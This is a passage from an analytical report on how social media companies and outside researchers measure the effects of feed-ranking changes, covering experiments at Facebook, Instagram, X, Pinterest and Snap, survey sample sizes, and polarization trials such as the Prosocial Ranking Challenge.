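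However, separating viewers and creators into isolated markets makes the feed worse. *The Price of Isolation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this at Snap, the owner of Snapchat, by running separate markets with identical ranking. With 10% of viewers in each market, cutting the share of creators they could see from 70% to 10% reduced viewing time on new, unfamiliar content by 12.3%. In a market with only 2% of viewers and creators, the reduction was 29.8%. The effect on the whole feed was about a tenth as large.

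The loss arises because the best match among a few creators is usually worse than the best among many. A larger platform doesn't necessarily avoid this loss. Shen and colleagues show that if match quality has a heavy tail, meaning that a few posts suit a viewer far better than the rest, the proportional loss approaches $1-p^{1/\alpha}$, which doesn't depend on the platform's size. Here $p$ is the fraction of creators kept, and a smaller $\alpha$ means a heavier tail. With $p = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 10$, the loss is about 21%.

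A company could instead launch a formula in some countries and not others. Most local publishers and parties would then face a single formula, and could respond to it fully. But there are few countries to compare, and an election or a scandal in one of them could obscure the formula's effect.

### A sleep reminder that kept people up

Producers change a recommender's training data, and the company can also change it by promoting something. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) found this in a field experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms.

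The platform recruited 28 celebrities to record short videos telling viewers it was late and they should go to bed. From April 29 to May 6, 2022, it raised the ranking scores of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users. The boost stopped once a user had received one reminder, while a typical user received about 400 videos a day. Luo and colleagues analysed 100,000 users from the boosted group, of whom 18.5% received a reminder, and 100,000 from the rest, of whom 2.3% did.

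During the campaign, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the boosted group than in the control group, and total use was 2.18% higher. Total use remained 0.8% to 1% higher for the next six weeks. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher after eight weeks, long after the boost had ended.

Luo and colleagues think the recommender learned about its users from the reminders. It had rarely shown celebrity videos to some people who would have enjoyed them, so it had little data to correct that mistake until the campaign. Afterwards, the boosted group's feeds contained more videos on topics that celebrity fans already tended to watch, such as games and anime, and fewer about books and cars. Time spent on live streams, which the boosted ranking system didn't select, stayed the same. This counts against the idea that the celebrities had simply made people fonder of the app.

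The rise in use is well supported, because the platform assigned users at random and people who never opened the app at night showed no effect. The explanation is less certain. The researchers inferred from the feeds what the recommender had learned, and games gained more than celebrity videos, which is odd if the recommender had mainly learned that people liked celebrities. The effect is also surprisingly large. If it came entirely from the additional people who saw a reminder, their late-night use nearly doubled after one clip of under 30 seconds. Some of them may have stayed up late once and formed a habit.

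The true effect could be even larger. The recommender trains on data from all users, so data from the boosted group probably changed the control group's feeds too, which would shrink the measured difference.

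## How the companies measured the effects

A company that changes its ranking can measure the effects in several ways, which often give conflicting results. Clicks and views respond within days, and the data covers nearly every user. Satisfaction, well-being and retention change slowly, if at all, and companies have much less data on them.

### Launch tests and holdouts

A launch test lasts a week or two and is good at detecting small changes in things people do often. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes longer tests at Pinterest, an image-sharing service, which ran on 1.5% of traffic for three to four weeks. These tests could detect a 0.1% rise in "successful sessions", meaning visits in which the user took an action such as searching, saving an image or clicking on one.

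A short test can miss changes in people's habits, which take time. Someone who clicks on a misleading headline adds to the click count today, but it may take months of disappointing articles before she opens Facebook less often. A holdout can detect this change, but its results are harder to interpret because the company launches many changes while it runs, and the comparison measures only their combined effect.

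The length of a test can matter a lot, as Facebook's "minimal integrity holdout" shows. Facebook randomly gave some users a ranking formula with fewer quality terms, which promote or demote posts by their quality scores. Removing the terms for clickbait and for "ad farms", sites that exist mainly to show advertisements, mattered most. After a month, the users with the reduced formula were more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more impressions (posts shown to them). After two years they were less active than other users, according to a 2023 book by the reporter Jeff Horwitz that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

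They don't give the size of the eventual loss or the month in which the gain became a loss. The timing matters because teams typically measure their goals over 6 to 12 months. If the 0.4% gain shrank by 0.05 percentage points every month after the first, it would reach zero after nine months. A six-month holdout would still show a gain of 0.15% and a twelve-month holdout a loss of 0.15%, so two careful teams could reach opposite conclusions about the same formula. The delay also varies. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, the lost watch time recovered within three months.

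Even a very long holdout won't show a retention benefit from every demotion. Cunningham writes that low-quality posts, such as clickbait and scams, tend to repel users, while "sensitive" posts, such as nudity, hate speech and partisan attacks, typically attract them. If he is right, a company that judges its ranking purely by retention will eventually find a reason to demote clickbait, but not hate speech.

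In a more recent case at Pinterest, later results differed from early ones. Users tap an image to enlarge it, and Wang and colleagues treated closing the enlarged image within a second and doing nothing further as a bad sign. They trained a model to predict these quick exits and lowered the scores of images likely to cause them. Overall measures for the home feed improved, but longer measurement showed retention and engagement declining among less active ("non-core") users. Some of the home feed's gain had also been taken from other parts of the app.

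The team concluded that a one-second cutoff was too long for these users, who were already fairly likely to save or click after half a second. When it cut theirs to half a second, a month-long test showed positive trends in daily and weekly users for both groups. Wang and colleagues don't say how large the earlier decline was. Their test was also much shorter than Facebook's two-year holdout, so the repaired version could still have effects that nobody has seen.

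### Surveys about posts, visits and the past week

An item-level survey can show whether people valued a particular post, including one they scrolled past. It is less useful for problems that build up over a whole visit because each answer concerns a single recommendation, as Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge. Someone might rate each of thirty videos as worth her time and still regret the hour she spent watching them. Meta also says it still needs to reduce bias in how it samples and delivers its Reels survey.

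Some surveys are about a single visit. In 2023 YouTube asked people which problems they had noticed on their homepage that day, offering choices such as too many clickbait videos or too few new topics and channels. Other surveys cover a longer period. Meta's TRIPS, short for "tracking reach of integrity problems survey", asked Facebook and Instagram users about bad experiences in the previous seven days, including bullying, nudity, misinformation, impersonation and links to pages with too many ads.

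TRIPS can find harm that automated classifiers miss. A classifier labels "see you at school tomorrow" as harmless, but someone who receives it from a bully can report the harm in the survey. The survey can also detect changes in severity. In a 2020 comparison with a holdout, Instagram found that its recent changes had made the bullying that people reported less severe but had not made bullying less common.

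User surveys are worse at measuring harms that people don't notice. A user who believes a false post won't report having seen misinformation. An in-app survey also can't reach people who have stopped opening the app, so average satisfaction could rise because the unhappiest users left.

These questions also need large samples, though not impossibly large ones. If 5% of users report bullying in a given week, detecting a fall to 4.5% takes about 28,000 answers from each group. Cunningham and colleagues quote one platform's advice that "a narrow scope works" and that reducing unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers is possible, while raising general well-being is quite difficult. Similarly, when Instagram tested hiding like counts, reports of negative social comparison fell by 2%, but general well-being did not measurably change.

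### Why satisfaction and well-being seldom move

Researchers often express the effect on a survey answer in standard deviations, a measure of how much answers vary from person to person. If satisfaction on a five-point scale has a standard deviation of one point, an effect of 0.05 standard deviations is the same as one user in twenty giving a rating one point higher.

The number of people an experiment needs depends on the size of the effect, $d$, and on how much risk of error the company accepts. A common choice is a 5% test, which reports an effect only 5% of the time when there is none, with 80% power, meaning that it detects a real effect of size $d$ 80% of the time. The number of people in each of two equal groups is then

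$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Because $d$ is squared, an effect one fifth as large takes 25 times as many people to detect.

| Effect, in standard deviations | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6,300 |
| 0.02 | 39,000 |
| 0.01 | 157,000 |
| 0.005 | 628,000 |

These numbers include only the people who answer. If only one in fifty users answers, a company that wants 157,000 answers in each of two groups has to ask almost 16 million users.

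Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically move well-being, polarization and similar outcomes by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. A large platform can easily survey 6,300 people per group, so small samples aren't the whole explanation. Any one change does seem to have only a small effect on an average user over that period. Most changes replace only a few posts in a feed.

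Ranking changes should affect users' satisfaction with the service itself, but the effect is usually too small to be a useful guide. Facebook's shift to meaningful social interactions barely changed it. Facebook also asked users whether the company "cares about you", and ranking changes generally had no significant effect on the answers, even with large samples. An internal document called such measures "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions."

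A drastic change to the feed can affect how satisfied users say they are. In a months-long test in six countries, including Sri Lanka and Slovakia, Facebook put posts from friends and family in one feed and posts from companies, celebrities and media outlets in another. It ended the test in March 2018 after users said in surveys that they were less satisfied (Vanian, 2018, *Facebook Just Ended This Big News Feed Test*).

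A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that there was no effect. An experiment with 6,300 people per group would miss a real effect of 0.01 standard deviations about nine times in ten. That effect would be trivial for one person, but on a service with a billion users it would be equivalent to ten million people each giving a rating one point lower. These experiments also can't measure effects that reach everyone, such as changes in what producers post.

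### Small averages and large effects on a few

An average effect of 0.01 standard deviations might mean that everyone is very slightly worse off, or that 2% of users are worse off by 0.5 standard deviations, a serious harm, while the other 98% are unaffected. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of diet videos, which may be fine for most people but harmful in large numbers to someone with an eating disorder.

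A company can detect the harm much more easily if it knows which users are vulnerable. By the formula above, detecting an effect of 0.5 standard deviations requires only 63 people per group. An experiment with 6,300 people per group would include 126 members of the vulnerable 2% in each, which is more than enough, though it would probably be too small to detect the average effect across all users.

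A larger sample doesn't help detect harm in the average if gains and losses cancel. For example, if 2% of users lose 0.49 standard deviations and the rest gain 0.01, the average change is zero.

Deciding which groups to examine is difficult in practice. A platform may not know who has an eating disorder, and may have good privacy reasons for not trying to find out. Checking many groups also produces false alarms. If a change has no effect on anyone, about five of 100 separate tests at the 5% significance level will still show an effect. A company can reduce this problem by choosing a few groups in advance, such as new users or teenagers, or by checking whether a surprising result holds in a second experiment.

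Platforms disagree about how often such differences arise. At the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe, several said they frequently saw large differences between countries, age groups, and frequent and occasional users. Others thought most ranking changes had similar proportional effects on everyone. Even then, the absolute effects can differ widely, because a 10% rise adds more misinformation for someone who already sees a lot of it. YouTube has tried a change meant to reduce "unhealthy" viewing among the 5% of users most exposed to it, rather than for the average user.

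### Comparisons with a chronological feed

Companies have measured the largest effects when they removed most of the ranking. In the 2018 test of a partly chronological feed, time spent on Facebook was down 3% after ten days. Twitter had kept a group of users on a chronological timeline since 2016, and Cunningham and colleagues report that these users had about 38% fewer impressions per day. Several other platforms told the workshop that time spent and retention remained substantially lower in similar chronological groups for months or years.

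These comparisons don't isolate the effect of ranking by engagement. The normal feed also included quality terms, and the "chronological" feeds typically kept some quality filters and variety rules. This may be why chronological users sometimes see a larger proportion of bad posts. Bandy and Lazovich (2023), in *Exposure to Marginally Abusive Content on Twitter*, found that ranked timelines had a slightly lower rate of marginally abusive tweets but showed more of them in total, because people with these timelines saw more tweets. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the rate was about 8% higher for chronological users. Because these users had 38% fewer impressions, their total exposure would still be about a third lower.

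In February 2018 a Facebook researcher almost completely turned off ranking for 0.05% of users. *Facebook Removed The News Feed Algorithm In An Experiment* (Kantrowitz, 2021) reports the results from the leaked documents. Engagement dropped significantly, and people hid 50% more posts and saw twice as many posts from public pages they didn't follow. They also spent more time scrolling in search of something interesting and saw more advertisements as they scrolled, so Facebook made more money.

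This may be the experiment in which time spent fell by 3%, since people could have spent more time scrolling through the feed and less on the rest of Facebook. Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021) took the result as evidence against the idea that Facebook cares only about profit, because Facebook kept the ranking. But the article concedes that annoyed users might eventually have left, which would have reduced Facebook's revenue. Even a company that wanted only long-run profit would therefore have had good reason to give up the short-run gain.

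Adam Mosseri, who ran Facebook's News Feed in 2018 and now heads Instagram, told Australian journalists on September 10, 2026, that engagement can fall by as much as 50% on a chronological feed and that satisfaction drops sharply, according to *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm* (Constantin, 2026). He said such a feed fills up with posts from companies, brands and publishers.

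"As much as" suggests that 50% is the largest fall, not the average. In the 2020 election experiments, time spent on Instagram fell by only about 10% over three months, though time and engagement are different measures. Mosseri also had an interest in the matter, because Australia was consulting on rules that could return users to a chronological feed. Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram Chief warns against eliminating algorithms*, reports that Mosseri was in Australia to launch a series in which celebrities discuss how algorithms help them explore their interests. The drop in satisfaction would be the more important result, because ranking changes seldom affect satisfaction, but Mosseri gave no figure for it.

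### Whether less use is a harm

Constantin objects that the Australian bill is meant to bring about the outcome Mosseri warns of, since its supporters regard time on the platform as part of the harm. This is a fair reply to the engagement figure but not to the claim about satisfaction, which would count against a chronological feed even for someone who wants people to use Instagram less.

The best argument for treating a drop in use as a harm is that people are free to close the app. If they leave sooner or come back less often when the feed changes, the simplest explanation is that they like it less. A drop in retention is stronger evidence of this than a drop in time spent, because someone who can't find what she wants may scroll for longer but has a reason not to come back.

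But time spent can rise when users' experience gets worse and fall when it improves. It rose in Facebook's unranked feed, although people were hiding many more posts. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment, run outside the companies, in which a browser extension hid toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. Time spent fell. Part of the drop may have occurred because hiding posts left less to read. Still, few people would say that seeing less abuse and spending less time online harmed users.

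Explaining a drop in use therefore requires a second measurement. If satisfaction also falls and people hide more posts, the feed has probably got worse. If satisfaction stays the same or rises, people may have found what they wanted sooner or stopped doing something they regretted. Companies have the data to make this comparison for every major test, but the public record usually includes only one of the two measurements.

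### Short-run stand-ins for retention

Directly testing which ranking weights raise retention takes a very large number of users and experiments. If half of all users open an app on a given day, detecting a 0.1% increase in that number, from 50% to 50.05%, takes about 15.7 million people per group. Averaging over many days reduces the number of people needed, but even ten weights with three possible values each give 59,049 formulas to try.

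Participants in the workshop nevertheless agreed that actions that take more time, effort or intention tend to deserve more weight. For example, a long comment should generally count more than a short one, a repost with text more than one without, and following a producer more than viewing her post. This guidance is useful, but it doesn't specify how much weight each action should get.

Companies therefore look for a stand-in that they can measure within days and that predicts whether people will still be using the service months later. Changing the stand-in must also change how much people use the service. Suppose people who save images on Pinterest are active 12 days a month and other users are active 8. If saving causes the difference, a new formula that gets one more user in a hundred to save images will add an average of 0.04 active days a month per user, but it will add nothing if keen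 users simply save more.

Meta (2022) describes an Instagram model that sent a daily digest only to people who were likely to click on it. Click rates rose significantly, but many of the digests went to active users who would have seen the same stories anyway. The click rate can also rise because a company sends fewer notifications. If someone gets ten notifications and clicks on one, dropping five that she would have ignored doubles her click rate without changing anything she does. Meta's *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025) reports fewer notifications and a higher click rate. These results are consistent with a better service but don't show that people remained users for longer.

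*Save, Revisit, Retain* (Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues, 2025) describes a more careful example at Pinterest, which used return visits to saved images as the stand-in. People who went back to a saved image sooner were active on more days in the following month, but the researchers point out that active users may simply come back sooner. The researchers added to the ranking formula a prediction of whether a user would save an image and look at it again, mostly within a week. They then ran a two-month A/B test with about 12 million users in each group. Taps on saved images within a week rose by 1.18%, and the number of active users rose by 0.1%. Because the test measured both return visits and active users, it gives some evidence that the stand-in works, at least over two months.

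Wang and colleagues searched for stand-ins more systematically. They looked at what Pinterest users did on one particular day, choosing users who had been active on at most one day in each of the two weeks before it. About 4% then became regular users, active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. The researchers tested roughly a thousand measures of behaviour to see which predicted that a user would become regular.

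People who clicked more than usual for them were more likely to become regular users, but their clicks were high partly because they were browsing more. When the researchers divided clicks by the number of images the person had seen, the relationship reversed. Saving images and exploring related ones predicted regular use under both methods. The resulting model was only moderately accurate. Given one person who became a regular user and one who didn't, it ranked them correctly 65–70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

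The researchers used the model only to choose candidate stand-ins for retention, which they then tested in live experiments. Rewarding recommendations that led to downloads or screenshots later in the visit raised weekly users by 0.1%. Their broader explanation, that deeper actions produce longer visits and longer visits bring people back sooner, rests on correlations. Longer visits are also a risky stand-in because people scrolled for longer when Facebook's ranking was turned off. Wang and colleagues also warn that a fixed stand-in can become outdated as users' interests change, so a company has to keep checking it against retention.

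## Outside experiments that swapped the objective

Companies rarely publish how ranking changes affect people's political attitudes. Since 2020, outside researchers have run experiments that ranked people's feeds in new ways and then surveyed the participants. Most of these experiments measured affective polarization, the gap between how people feel about their own party and the other one. They usually used a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party's supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

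### Chronological feeds in the 2020 US election

For *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to show some users the newest posts first, while a control group kept the normal algorithm. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023). The experiment ran from September 24 to December 23, 2020.

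Cunningham and colleagues report that people with the chronological feed spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram. Some of that time went to other apps. Iyer (2023) reports increases of 36% for TikTok and 20% for YouTube in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*.

On Facebook, the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by about 70%, while uncivil content fell by almost half. Content from like-minded sources fell from 53.7% of what people saw to 48.1%, and content from sources with opposing political views fell from 20.7% to 18.7%.

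After three months, the two groups did not differ significantly in affective polarization, issue polarization, or political knowledge. Some effects may have cancelled out, since more misinformation could harden attitudes while less abuse could soften them.

Other experiments from the same project made narrower changes. One cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third and found no measurable effect on eight political attitudes. Another removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds. CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* reports that this cut political news by more than half and content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6%. Participants knew less about the news afterwards, but polarization did not change significantly. *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026) describes an experiment that cut exposure to untrustworthy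 sources by about 70% and also found no measurable effect on attitudes. Average users already saw little of this content, so the cut may have changed only a few posts in their feeds.

### Emergency changes during the experiment

Around the 2020 election, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking to slow the spread of false claims of voter fraud. The changes altered the control group's feed partway through the experiment, and Guess and colleagues did not report them. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) argued in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that readers might wrongly conclude that Facebook's ordinary algorithm reduces misinformation.

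Using a separate Meta dataset, they estimated that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by around 24% between November 3, 2020, and March 8, 2021. In the experiment, the algorithmic feed had 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. This is the same difference as the 70% increase, calculated relative to the chronological feed instead of the algorithmic one.

By a rough calculation, if the emergency changes lowered the algorithmic feed's share of untrustworthy content by 24% throughout the experiment and left the chronological feed alone, an unaltered algorithm would have shown 22% less of it than the chronological feed, not 40.9% less. But November 3 came almost six weeks into the experiment, and allowing for that makes the figure about 32%. So the emergency changes probably explain only part of the difference.

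This is only a rough guide because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently. Bagchi and colleagues used outside ratings of news sites, while Guess and colleagues counted any post from an account with at least two misinformation reports. Election rumours may also have risen sharply in November, in which case the changes had a larger effect than the 24% suggests.

Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their article that another alternative to the normal algorithm might have given different results. That caveat is fair but doesn't cover a change to the normal algorithm itself. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, a response to two of the study's co-authors, objects that none of the project's original publications explicitly mentioned the emergency measures.

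Meta's role made the omission more awkward. According to University College Dublin, where one of the critics works, Meta funded the study and supplied 12 of its co-authors, though the article states that the company had no right to approve it before publication. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, thought Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence. He also called the studies rigorous and carefully checked, Iyer reports.

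The dispute also affects the polarization result. If the emergency changes made the algorithmic feed calmer than usual, they made the two groups' feeds more alike, and an effect of the ordinary algorithm would have been harder to detect.

### Ranking tweets by what users say they want

A chronological feed removes an objective without replacing it. Smitha Milli and colleagues made a more direct comparison on Twitter in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, published in a journal in 2025. Participants saw tweets from their own engagement-ranked timeline and from a chronological one, and answered questions about each tweet.

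Twitter's engagement ranking favoured angry tweets and tweets hostile to the other party. People did not prefer the political tweets it picked. Cunningham and colleagues report that when people were asked whether they wanted to see tweets of a given type, their answers were 0.18 standard deviations lower for political tweets.

The researchers then sorted the tweets by these answers. The resulting timeline contained less anger and hostility, but it may also have shown people fewer tweets from the other political side. Nobody used the timeline as a feed, so the study shows which tweets a stated-preference objective would select, but not whether people would return to read them or change their views.

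El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues (2026), in *BONSAI*, tested feeds of this kind with fifteen users of Bluesky, a smaller social network. The users described what they wanted in their own words, and a language model scored posts against each description. Over several weeks they found new content and filtered out posts they disliked, but building a feed took more effort than they were used to. The study was small and had no control group, so it mainly shows that such feeds can work for people willing to make the effort.

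### Moving hostile posts up and down

Experiments that depend on a platform's cooperation are rare, as CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025) points out. A browser extension can reorder the posts without that cooperation by intercepting the feed before it reaches the user's screen.

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used this method with 1,256 people on X during the 2024 US election campaign. A language model scored each post for antidemocratic attitudes and hostility towards the other party. The extension moved high-scoring posts down the feed for some participants and up for others.

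Ten days of this shifted feelings by about 2 degrees on the 100-point thermometer. People became warmer towards the other party when they saw fewer hostile posts and colder when they saw more, with no detectable difference between Democrats and Republicans. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that the effect is about as large as the change that usually takes three years in the United States. People who saw less hostility also spent less time on the platform.

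The effects went in both directions, which is good evidence that hostile posts affect people's feelings. The chronological experiment might have missed such an effect because it changed the whole feed at once, whereas Piccardi and colleagues changed the position of only one kind of post. However, their experiment lasted only ten days, and the effect may fade when the feed returns to normal.

### Turning X's algorithm on and off

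In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned active American users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Some participants had already been using the algorithmic feed and others had not, so the researchers could separately measure the effects of turning the algorithm on and turning it off.

Turning the ranking algorithm on increased engagement and made people's opinions more conservative, particularly on policy priorities, the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. Turning it off had no comparable effect, and neither change significantly altered affective polarization.

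The researchers' explanation is that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and that people kept following these accounts after it was turned off. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, so it still reflects the algorithm's influence on whom they followed. If Facebook works similarly, the 2020 experiment may have found no effect because its participants had already used the algorithm for years. The experiment tested whether removing the algorithm changes attitudes, not whether the algorithm had ever changed them. Alternatively, Facebook's algorithm in 2020 may not have changed attitudes.

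### Five rankings on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest of these trials and the only one to compare several new objectives. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension changed the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of American volunteers on desktop computers. The main sample was 9,386 people who kept the extension for at least a week. Of these, 2,729 saw the platforms' own ranking, and each of the five alternatives was shown to between 1,312 and 1,444 people.

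| Ranking | What it does |
|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moves up posts and comments that show qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Does the same, and moves down insults, threats, fearmongering and outrage |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaces the most political fifth of posts with ones that defy party stereotypes, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democrat |
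| Diverse Approval | Replaces posts on political and social issues with ones that a language model expects both parties to value |
| Add News | Adds posts from 95 reliable news outlets, up to 15% of the feed |

A panel of academics chose the last three in an open competition. The organizers added the first two, which use classifiers from Jigsaw, a Google unit that helped fund those tests. The second ranking scores an item as

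$$\text{score} = \bar{b} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bar{r} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bar{t}$$

where $\bar b$ is the average of six constructive qualities, $\bar r$ is the average for divisive rhetoric such as fearmongering and stereotyping, and $\bar t$ is the average for toxicity, insults, threats and attacks on identity. The first ranking uses $\bar b$ alone. Suppose a well-argued but nasty post has $\bar b = 0.5$, $\bar r = 0.6$ and $\bar t = 0.4$, and a mild one has $\bar b = 0.3$ and zeros for the rest. The first ranking puts the nasty post on top, by 0.5 to 0.3. The second puts the mild post on top, by 0.3 to 0.

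Neither formula has a term for engagement. But the extension could only reorder the first 50 or so posts that a platform sent, so the platform's objective still determined which posts were available to rank. Within that list, the average post moved by about 30% of the list's length, or 15 places out of 50.

### Effects on polarization

Across all five rankings, an index of affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The index combines the thermometer with questions about how comfortable people are having friends from each party. In the table, an asterisk marks results significant at the 5% level, and time is in minutes per day.

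| Ranking | Polarization (standard deviations) | Time on Facebook | Time on X | Time on Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |

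The estimated effect on polarization is negative for all five rankings. This is encouraging, but less so than the same result from five separate trials, because the rankings share one control group. If that group became slightly more polarized by chance, every ranking would look better.

The paper also reports that the thermometer gap narrowed by 1.5 degrees, about 4% of the average gap of 40 degrees, and compares this with two and a half years of the usual rise. The 1.5-degree estimate is less certain than the result for the index. Its margin of error runs from a fall of 3 degrees to no change, and it isn't statistically significant at the 5% level.

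The index itself passes that level, but not by much, since its estimate and standard error imply a p-value of about 0.02. Stray and colleagues had registered ten main outcomes in advance, and a strict correction for ten tests would require a p-value below 0.005. The trial found no significant effect on support for partisan violence, empathy with the other party, well-being or knowledge of the news. Even Add News, which its designers built to improve knowledge, did not measurably improve it.

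A small reduction in polarization seems more likely than not, mostly because Piccardi and colleagues found one of similar size with a different ranking. It is less clear which of the five rankings works best. The bridging score produced a significant result only when combined with the penalty for toxic posts, but the difference between the rankings with and without the penalty was not significant.

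### Approval across divided groups

Diverse Approval is a form of bridging-based ranking, which rewards posts that appeal to people who usually disagree. The idea had some support before the trial. Cunningham and colleagues report that a 2020 Facebook study found comments with engagement from politically diverse users tended to be much higher quality than those with a uniform audience. Similarly, X shows Community Notes, which are user-written corrections, only when people with different views rate them as helpful.

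In the trial, a language model rated each post from 1 to 5 for how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Republican would find it, and did the same for an average Democrat. The lower rating became the post's score:

$$\text{bridging score} = \min(r_{\text{Rep}},\, r_{\text{Dem}})$$

A post's score was the lower of the two parties' ratings, and it needed at least 3 to qualify. A post that both parties would rate 3 therefore qualified, but one that Democrats would rate 5 and Republicans 2 did not, even though its average of 3.5 was higher. Taking the minimum kept one party's strong approval from making up for the other's dislike.

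The ranking had no significant effect on polarization and cut time on X by about a sixth. This result is disappointing, but it is only weak evidence against bridging in general. The margin of error includes an effect as large as that of Add News. The trial also relied on a model's predictions of approval, which the team did not systematically check against real people, whereas the Facebook study and Community Notes used actual reactions. Finally, the ranking changed only posts about political and social issues, so it left hostility in the comments and elsewhere in the feed unchanged.

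### Time spent and user experience

According to the paper's subtitle, the new rankings reduce polarization "without Sacrificing Engagement". According to its summary, they reduced active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 minutes on X. These changes are small in absolute terms because participants averaged only about eight and a half minutes a day on the three sites combined. Time fell by roughly 7% on Facebook and 11% on Reddit, and rose by roughly 11% on X.

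Facebook would reject almost any launch that caused a 7% loss. The increase in time spent on X is more surprising, because outsiders replaced a ranking that the company had tuned for years. Stray and colleagues conclude that platforms may still be able to benefit society without hurting their business. X may simply have been promoting posts that drove some people away. Participants leaned Democratic, so they might have disliked X's default feed more than most users do, but time on X did not rise significantly more for Democrats than for others.

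But the increase probably doesn't describe all five rankings. The summary figures for time almost exactly match the combined figures for the two bridging rankings on every platform, even though Diverse Approval sharply reduced time on X. A simple average of the five estimates for X is only 0.13 minutes. The mismatch is probably because the statistical model compares people who are the same number of days past their start date. The other three rankings started about a month later than the date assigned to most of the control group, so they may have contributed almost nothing to the combined estimate. The separate results in the table don't have this problem.

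The extension also measured only desktop use. Someone who spent less time on Facebook at her computer may have spent more on her phone, where her feed was unchanged.

Users' reported experiences got slightly worse. An index of questions about meaningful connections, useful learning, upsetting experiences and content that is "bad for the world" fell by 0.038 standard deviations. Most of the decline came from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, which showed people posts from accounts they had not chosen to follow. Add News had the largest estimated reduction in polarization but the worst effect on experience. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic had nearly the same estimated reduction with no significant harm to experience, which makes it the most promising of the five.

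### From individual users to a whole platform

All of these trials changed the feeds of only a tiny share of users. As in an ordinary A/B test, producers therefore had no reason to change their work, and participants' friends still used the normal ranking. Even in the 2020 group that had chronological feeds, much of what people read had first reached their friends through the algorithm.

Stray and colleagues expect a ranking to reduce polarization more if a platform adopts it for everyone, because politicians and journalists would then benefit from writing constructively. They also point out that the trial could not reach phones, where most people use social media. Both arguments are reasonable, but the trial did not test them.

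The volunteers were unusual too. More than 255,000 people started the screening survey for the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, and fewer than 4% were included in the main sample. Only 3,739 people completed the final survey, although the researchers found no sign that any ranking made people more likely to drop out. In the 2020 reshare experiment, the control group spent 73% more time on Facebook each day than the average monthly user.

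Six months is long compared with the other trials. Stray and colleagues suspect that users had fully adjusted by then, since people in the industry say adjustment takes about three months. Three months isn't always long enough, as Facebook's two-year holdout with fewer quality terms showed.

A platform-wide launch would also give people more reason to game the classifiers. The Jigsaw rankings originally included a score for nuance, but the team dropped it after finding that it mostly measured comment length. The mistake was harmless in a trial, but if Facebook ranked every comment that way, people who wanted an audience would soon learn to write longer ones.

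## Stated goals and the metrics that decide what is launched

Outside researchers can show that a different ranking is possible, but the company that runs the service decides whether to adopt it, usually after a launch test. If a fall in one metric is enough to stop a launch, that metric limits how the service can change, whatever goal the company has announced. In that sense, the metric may be the company's working objective. Decisions at Facebook, Instagram, X and YouTube give this idea a good deal of support, though some don't fit it.

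### The April 2020 briefing

In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on false and divisive posts, briefed Mark Zuckerberg on several proposed fixes. One would have stopped ranking any post higher because of its downstream MSI (predicted activity further along a chain of reshares). Facebook was already doing this for civic and health posts, and had made changes in a few countries such as Ethiopia and Myanmar.

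She wrote to colleagues afterwards, in a memo that Hagey and Horwitz quote, "Mark doesn't think we could go broad." He was open to testing the idea, but she added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

This condition rules out a material loss of MSI, but Stepanov didn't record what counted as material or how much misinformation would have justified such a loss. The memo is her summary of a meeting, so Zuckerberg may have said more than she wrote down.

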